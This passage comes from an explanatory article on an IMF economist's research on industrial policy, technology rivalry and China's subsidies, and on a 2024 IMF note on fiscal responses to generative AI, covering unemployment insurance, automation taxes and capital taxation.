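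The chapter also describes the failure of Japan's Fifth Generation program, set up in 1982 to develop parallel computers for AI. The program relied too narrowly on universities, and its long horizon discouraged firms from taking part. Competing technologies advanced faster than expected, and the program ended after 13 years.

### When a leading country gains from cutting off a rival

The spillover model leaves out rivalry between countries, which Garcia-Macia had studied earlier with Rishi Goyal. Their 2020 paper, *Technological and Economic Decoupling in the Cyber Era*, models two countries competing to supply a digital product. High fixed costs favor a single producer, which earns monopoly profits. Economists already knew that a country might ban imports to keep such profits at home. Garcia-Macia and Goyal showed that the technological leader may also gain by banning exports, because its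 rival learns from using the product.

An export ban can benefit the leader if its rival would otherwise overtake it. If both countries are expected to advance at the same rate, the leader only needs to block imports from its rival, which then lacks the sales to bring down its costs. The threat of retaliation may prevent import bans, but it is less effective against export bans, which only the leader has reason to impose. Either ban slows the spread of technology and harms the world economy. In a shorter article, *Multilateral Cooperation and the Digital Economy* (2021), Goyal and Garcia-Macia argued for international cooperation but expected strong domestic resistance to it.

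### What industrial policy costs China

*Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025) uses listed firms' financial reports and the land registry to estimate the value of government support for favored sectors through cash subsidies, tax benefits, cheap credit and cheap land. The total was about 4 percent of GDP a year, and tax benefits made up a growing share. IMF staff later used the estimate in a slide comparing countries' spending (IMF, 2025).

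They then used a model to estimate how the policies shifted capital and labor among a broad sample of firms. Subsidies tend to make firms produce too much, while trade and regulatory barriers hold production down. Together, these distortions lower China's total factor productivity by about 1.2 percent.

The two figures should not be added together. Most of the 4 percent is a transfer from the public to firms, while the 1.2 percent is output that China loses because its capital and labor are misallocated. The output figure excludes the benefits of any new technology that the support produced, so it doesn't measure the policy's full effect. Garcia-Macia and colleagues see the results as consistent with the IMF's advice that China scale back industrial policy and make it more transparent.

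### The case for industrial policy

The best argument for industrial policy is that some industries become productive only through experience. A new industry's costs may start high and fall as its firms learn, but private lenders may not finance the early losses. Temporary government support can then create an industry that later survives on its own. Garcia-Macia and Sollaci's model doesn't include this learning from production, so it leaves out much of what supporters of industrial policy hope to gain.

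Supporters point mainly to East Asia, where industries grew rapidly while governments promoted exports. VoxChina's *When Industrial Policy Meets Comparative Advantage* cites both studies that found positive effects, including Nathan Lane's work on South Korea, and studies that found waste. Korea and Taiwan also do well in Garcia-Macia and Sollaci's table, where their inventors are closest to the optimal distribution.

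The Fiscal Monitor chapter also includes successes. By one estimate, Airbus earned Europe a return of 6 to 11 percent on its investment, although Boeing lost more than $100 billion in profits. China's support for electric vehicles helped its manufacturers lead the world in sales. Consumer incentives alone cost about $50 billion between 2011 and 2019, and no one has established whether the benefits exceeded the full cost. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, read the chapter as endorsing sector-specific policy, but with many caveats.

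In China, government support works best when cities adapt it to local strengths, according to *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, a summary by Stanford's SCCEI of research by Hanming Fang, Ming Li and Guangli Lu. Firms in cities that copy others' policies have lower revenues, profits and productivity.

### What later IMF studies found

Later IMF research found small gains in the industries that governments supported. Aiyar and Benatiya Andaloussi (2025), in *Industrial Policy Can Lift Productivity—but Comes With Risks and Trade-offs*, reported that three years after a direct subsidy, an industry's value added was about 0.5 percent higher and its productivity 0.3 percent higher. In the sample, value added grew by an average of 6.5 percent a year and productivity by about 4 percent. Their simulations support the argument about learning if firms learn quickly, are not too far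 behind and can sell to large markets. But favored industries draw workers and capital from others, which can leave the whole economy less productive.

In *Shaping Innovation* (March 2026), Baquie, Huang and colleagues tested how policies supporting particular sectors affected patents in 177 countries between 2009 and 2019. Because governments may support sectors that are already doing well, the researchers isolated policies adopted in response to measures in politically distant countries. On average, an additional policy had no significant effect on domestic patent applications within four years. Applications from foreign inventors rose by 1.4 percent, but the effect faded after two years, probably because firms had only filed patents for existing inventions sooner.

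Domestic patents did increase when governments supported young industries or low-carbon technologies. These results are less secure because the same method of separating cause from effect could not be used for them. The estimates based on retaliatory policies may understate the effect of policies in general, since governments probably choose sectors less carefully when they retaliate. Four years is also a short time for research to produce patents.

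The results on low-carbon technologies fit Garcia-Macia and Sollaci's case for green support. The evidence for their main argument was weaker, since Baquie and colleagues found no increase in domestic patents within four years even when governments supported the sectors most central to the innovation network.

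## What does the IMF note he co-wrote on generative AI recommend?

In the June 2024 note *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI* (Brollo, Dabla-Norris and colleagues, 2024), Garcia-Macia and six IMF colleagues advised governments not to put a special tax on AI. They recommended better unemployment insurance and training, a review of tax breaks that reward firms for replacing workers, and more effective taxes on income from capital. They expected generative AI, software that produces text, images and other content, to raise productivity, but worried that it could spread much faster than steam engines, electricity or early computers had.

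Era Dabla-Norris and Ruud de Mooij led the work and presented it to the public, in remarks quoted by The National (2024) and in their blog post, *Fiscal Policy Can Help Broaden the Gains of AI to Humanity*. The note does not list who wrote which part, so it is unclear whether any particular recommendation is Garcia-Macia's.

The one documented link to his earlier research is the IMF's blog post on innovation policy, which he had signed two months before with Dabla-Norris and Li Liu, another of the seven authors. His work on innovation may explain why he joined the AI team, but that is an inference. He does not appear to have published his own views on AI risk or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

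### What happened when robots replaced workers

To see how public benefits cushion workers against automation, Garcia-Macia and his co-authors studied the spread of industrial robots in the United States between 2000 and 2007. They followed a method by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which compares local labor markets whose industries adopted robots at different rates. They then split the states into two groups by the generosity of their unemployment insurance, measured as the maximum benefit multiplied by how long it lasts.

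Robots reduced wages about two-thirds less in the more generous states, but their effect on employment was the same in both groups of states. The difference in wages was largest among workers without a college degree, perhaps because benefits gave them time to find jobs that suited their skills. One more robot per thousand workers raised the poverty rate by 0.3 percentage points, but most of that increase disappeared where cash assistance for poor families was more generous.

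The statistical method isolates the effect of robots better than the effect of benefits, because states set their own benefits. Generous states may also have higher minimum wages or stronger unions, which the listed controls do not cover. In addition, robots mainly displaced manual and routine workers, while generative AI is more likely to affect office workers, who often have more savings and depend less on benefits.

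### A simulated transition

For the future, Brollo and colleagues used a model of an economy with two sectors, only one of which automates. Firms in each sector combine labor with automated capital, meaning machines or software that can do the same work:

v = [s^(1/η) · n^((η−1)/η) + (1−s)^(1/η) · (A·m)^((η−1)/η)]^(η/(η−1))

Here n is labor, m is automated capital, A is the productivity of that capital, s is the weight of labor, and η measures how easily firms can substitute between labor and automated capital. The authors set s at 0.99, so automated capital starts out very small, and η at 2.5. They then let A quadruple by 2030 in one sector. If wages and machine prices stayed the same, firms there would want 32 (4^2.5) times as much machine work for each unit of human work.

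Employment in that sector falls by 20 percent over about 15 years, while wages in the economy rise by about 15 percent. Unemployment ends up lower than it began, because both sectors supply parts of the same final product and growth in one raises the demand for workers in the other. But in the years in between, workers who change sectors need retraining, firms post fewer vacancies, and the unemployed cut their spending sharply. People who still have jobs save more in case they lose them, which deepens the slump.

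The favorable outcome depends on the second sector, where nothing is automated. If AI took over tasks in most industries at once, displaced workers would have fewer industries to move to. The 20 percent figure is also more an assumption than a finding, since the authors chose the size of the shock to match a projection by the consulting firm McKinsey. With a shock about half as large, output rises by 17 percent and the labor share, the part of national income paid to workers, falls by 5 percentage points. Other forecasts they cite range from a GDP gain of 1 to 2 percent in ten years to a doubling of output in 15 years.

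The authors used the model to compare a permanent and a temporary increase in unemployment benefits, which start at half of a worker's previous wage. The permanent increase is one percentage point. The temporary increase begins when unemployment is more than one point above normal, and raises benefits by 0.6 points for each point that unemployment is above normal. At two points above normal, benefits would replace 51.2 percent of the previous wage.

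Both designs protect the spending of the unemployed, but the permanent increase also discourages people from looking for work and lowers overall welfare. The temporary one does best, especially when combined with training and help in finding a job. These are small changes, so the simulation is more useful for choosing a design than for deciding how generous benefits should be.

The authors recommended that benefits cover more workers, including the self-employed, that people keep their entitlements when they change jobs, and that payments last long enough for workers to retrain. They also suggested considering wage insurance, which temporarily tops up the pay of a displaced worker who accepts a worse-paid job. They advised against unconditional payments to everyone at the time, because job losses were not widespread and existing programs in most rich countries offered more protection for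 less money. They would reconsider if work became largely unnecessary.

### Should governments tax automation?

An automation tax is a tax on machines or software that replace workers. The usual economic argument against it is that taxes should not distort how firms produce. Suppose a task costs 100 with a worker and 95 with a machine. A tax of 10 on the machine makes the firm keep the worker, and society loses 5. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that the principle of not distorting production can hold even when a government must rely on imperfect taxes elsewhere.

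The example assumes that the worker quickly finds another job. If the worker spends months unemployed, at a cost of 30 to the worker and the public, using the machine costs society 125 in total and the tax prevents a loss. The firm ignores the 30 because it doesn't pay it. This transition cost justifies only a temporary tax, because it ends while the machine's advantage remains. Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi reached a similar conclusion in research that the note cites.

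Another argument for taxing automation is that it could reduce inequality. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning estimated that the best tax on robots would be 1 to 3.7 percent of their price, because slower automation supports the wages of low-skilled workers. Brollo and colleagues doubt that this applies to generative AI. If the technology mainly threatens middle or high earners, a tax that protects their jobs could leave the lowest-paid further behind, and a subsidy might be better.

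In the note's simulation, a temporary automation tax pays for unemployment benefits in place of a tax on wages. Fewer people lose their jobs, but average wages are lower because firms are less productive. The automation tax makes society worse off when changing sectors is fairly easy, but improves welfare when it is very hard, even if the government has no wish to redistribute income.

They still advised against the tax because it would be hard to apply. Tax authorities classify assets by features such as how long they last, and the same program may replace one employee and help another. Firms could also relabel their software or run it from abroad to avoid the tax. In theory, too, an automation tax is a second choice, because governments free to adjust their general taxes on capital and labor could use those to limit displacement.

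Some economists want to tax computing power instead, which would spare officials from judging what each program does. The Nobel laureate Simon Johnson called such a tax "a sensible policy lever to consider" for slowing automation, as quoted by the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes the idea. Computing power would be easier to measure, but the tax would fall equally on computing that helps workers or speeds up medical research, and data centers can move to avoid it. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, writing for Brookings in January 2026, compared the tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

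The note's advice against taxing AI therefore depends on how hard the tax would be to administer and how severe the disruption turns out to be. The authors acknowledge that faster and deeper job losses would strengthen the case for the tax.

The IMF has kept to a similar position. Its managing director, Georgieva (2026), wrote in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* that taxes should neither excessively favor nor impede automation. In November, Mann (2026) reported in *IMF Wants Tax Systems Ready for AI Age* that the IMF was still not proposing an AI tax. The US-based Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, ITEP (2026), was less settled, endorsing no single AI tax but including taxes on specific costs of AI among the options for Congress.

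### Tax breaks that favor software over workers

Many tax systems already influence automation through the rules for deducting investment costs. Economists summarize these rules in the marginal effective tax rate, a measure of how far taxes raise the pre-tax return an investment needs to break even. In a simplified form that ignores wear and borrowing, the required return is

p = r · (1 − τz) / (1 − τ),

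where r is the return investors want after tax, τ is the corporate tax rate, and z is the present value of the deductions for each dollar invested. The marginal effective tax rate is (p − r)/p. If investors want 5 percent, the tax rate is 25 percent and deductions are worth 60 cents per dollar, the investment must earn 5.67 percent, and the marginal effective tax rate is about 12 percent. If firms can deduct the whole cost at once, z is 1 and the rate falls to zero. This is called full expensing.

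Brollo and colleagues compared the tax rates on software, computers and acquired intellectual property with the rate on buildings, which tend to make workers more productive. Most countries tax software and computers more heavily than buildings, which discourages automation. Germany, the United States, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Singapore and Hong Kong do the opposite. Intellectual property such as patents gets favorable tax treatment almost everywhere.

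They advise countries whose tax systems favor labor-replacing assets to reconsider, and add that countries that tax these assets much more than others may be holding back productivity. The asset categories are crude, however. Computers replace some low-skilled workers and complement high-skilled ones, so changing how they are taxed would affect both uses.

Garcia-Macia and his co-authors wanted governments to reconsider the tax preference for equipment and software, and they expected full expensing in the United States to end by 2026. The share of the cost that firms could deduct immediately had been falling by 20 percentage points a year since 2023, but in July 2025 Congress permanently restored full expensing for equipment and purchased software in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Firms still have to spread deductions for most buildings over decades, apart from a temporary exception for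 factories.

The IMF has since presented immediate deductions more favorably. According to Lawder (2026), in *IMF research shows better tax system design can raise revenue*, the October 2026 Fiscal Monitor estimated that they could increase the long-run capital stock by 6.4 percent in advanced economies and 8.2 percent in low-income ones. The estimate assumes that governments still tax economic rents, which are profits above what it takes to make an investment worthwhile. The two positions are compatible if the deduction covers all assets equally, since the 2024 objection was to favoring some over others. But a general deduction would also make automation cheaper and would not slow displacement.

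### Should taxes on capital rise?

The authors recommend higher taxes on capital income, whether or not it comes from AI. In advanced economies, capital and labor faced similar average tax rates in the early 1980s. By 2018, the rate on capital was almost 10 percentage points lower than the rate on labor. With a gap of that size, a shift of 5 percent of national income from wages to profits would reduce government revenue by 0.5 percent of national income, just when the government needed to spend more on the unemployed.

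Capital income is also much more concentrated than labor income. In European countries, the top tenth of labor income earners receive 20 to 30 percent of all labor income, while the top tenth of capital income earners receive 60 to 95 percent of all capital income. The authors propose stronger corporate taxes, supported by the global minimum tax, as well as taxes on excess profits, better taxation of capital gains, and more information sharing between countries to catch tax evasion.

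They also examined whether lower corporate taxes had reduced the labor share. They estimate that a one-point cut in the corporate rate lowers the labor share by about 0.1 points, and a one-point rise in the top personal rate lowers it by 0.11. Between 2005 and 2018, the average corporate rate in advanced economies fell by 3.8 points and the top personal rate rose by 1.8, which together would explain a 0.58-point fall in the labor share. This evidence is weak. They describe the corporate tax effect as significant across 42 economies in the main text, but in the annex it is insignificant for that group and passes only a lenient significance test for advanced economies alone.

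The Cato Institute rejects the whole premise, disputing that labor's share has declined, that AI is accelerating workers' losses, and that the tax code undertaxes capital. The note's figures on average tax rates answer the last point, but not conclusively, because they leave property and wealth taxes out of the rate on capital. Including them would narrow the gap between the rates on capital and labor. In developing countries, capital already faces higher rates than labor.

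Other opponents worry that taxing capital discourages investment, which eventually lowers wages. A well-known theoretical result puts the best tax on capital income at zero, but the authors reply that this holds only under conditions that later research has found implausible. Their proposal to tax excess profits largely avoids the problem, since a firm that earns far more than it needs will usually invest anyway. The objection applies more to higher taxes on capital gains or ordinary corporate profits. Korinek and Lockwood prefer to rely more on consumption taxes as income from work shrinks.

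Capital can also move abroad. The IMF's October 2026 World Economic Outlook found that multinational companies move profits and investment between countries to reduce their taxes, according to Anadolu's *IMF warns debt-financed tax cuts increase global interest rates*. The 2024 note had already called for a common approach among countries to address this risk, so its proposal depends on cooperation that no single government can guarantee.

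### Public money for AI

Brollo and colleagues considered general support for AI innovation less of a priority in rich countries because companies were already investing heavily in AI. They recommended spending public money on fundamental research, on infrastructure such as electricity grids and internet connections, especially in developing countries, and on uses of AI in education, health care and government. They also suggested a tax on the carbon emissions of AI servers and an international research network modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

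The AI note recommends paying for retraining and social protection, which do not require officials to predict how a technology will be used. Unlike the April 2024 Fiscal Monitor chapter, it does not recommend favoring technologies that expand human capabilities. It describes that approach as desirable in theory but possibly beyond the administrative capacity of even advanced economies.

### Jobs and revenue since the note

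In October 2026, Georgieva saw "no apparent impact on the job market" so far. But she cited IMF research on Asia and the Pacific in which employers' demand for workers had fallen by about 10 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI. Stable total employment can hide losses among particular groups, and she was worried about the young. She said at the IMF's annual meetings that the net effect on jobs is positive, but that many of the new jobs are in poorly paid services. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI*, reported her example of young people serving coffee who would once have had routine professional jobs, though the example does not show how common such cases are.

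The danger to public revenue has received more attention since 2024. Taxes on labor provide two-thirds of US federal revenue, according to Wenger's *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (2026). At the IMF meetings, Adrian Brown of the Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that studies the economic effects of AI, presented a scenario to test how well budgets would hold up. It assumed that 30 percent of workers in OECD countries would lose their jobs to AI within ten years. Government revenue would fall by 3 to 4 percent, or by about 8 percent if profits also moved abroad, according to the Thai newspaper bangkokbiznews in *IMF ถกภาษีเอไอ* (2026).

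Dabla-Norris and Anh Nguyen, who co-wrote the note, returned to the subject in an IMF scenario exercise. In *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) considered two five-year paths, both with rapid technical progress. Adoption is uneven in one and very fast in the other, where job losses come sooner. They also reported that the effect on workers depends on which part of a job AI takes over, which the 2024 model leaves out. When AI takes over the expert part, more people can do the job, so employment may rise while wages stagnate or fall. When it takes over the simple part, fewer workers remain, but they earn more.

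On both paths, labor taxes could bring in less revenue while social spending rises. Barhoumi and colleagues also warned that social insurance tied to employment may become less effective, which would weaken the unemployment insurance central to the 2024 recommendations.
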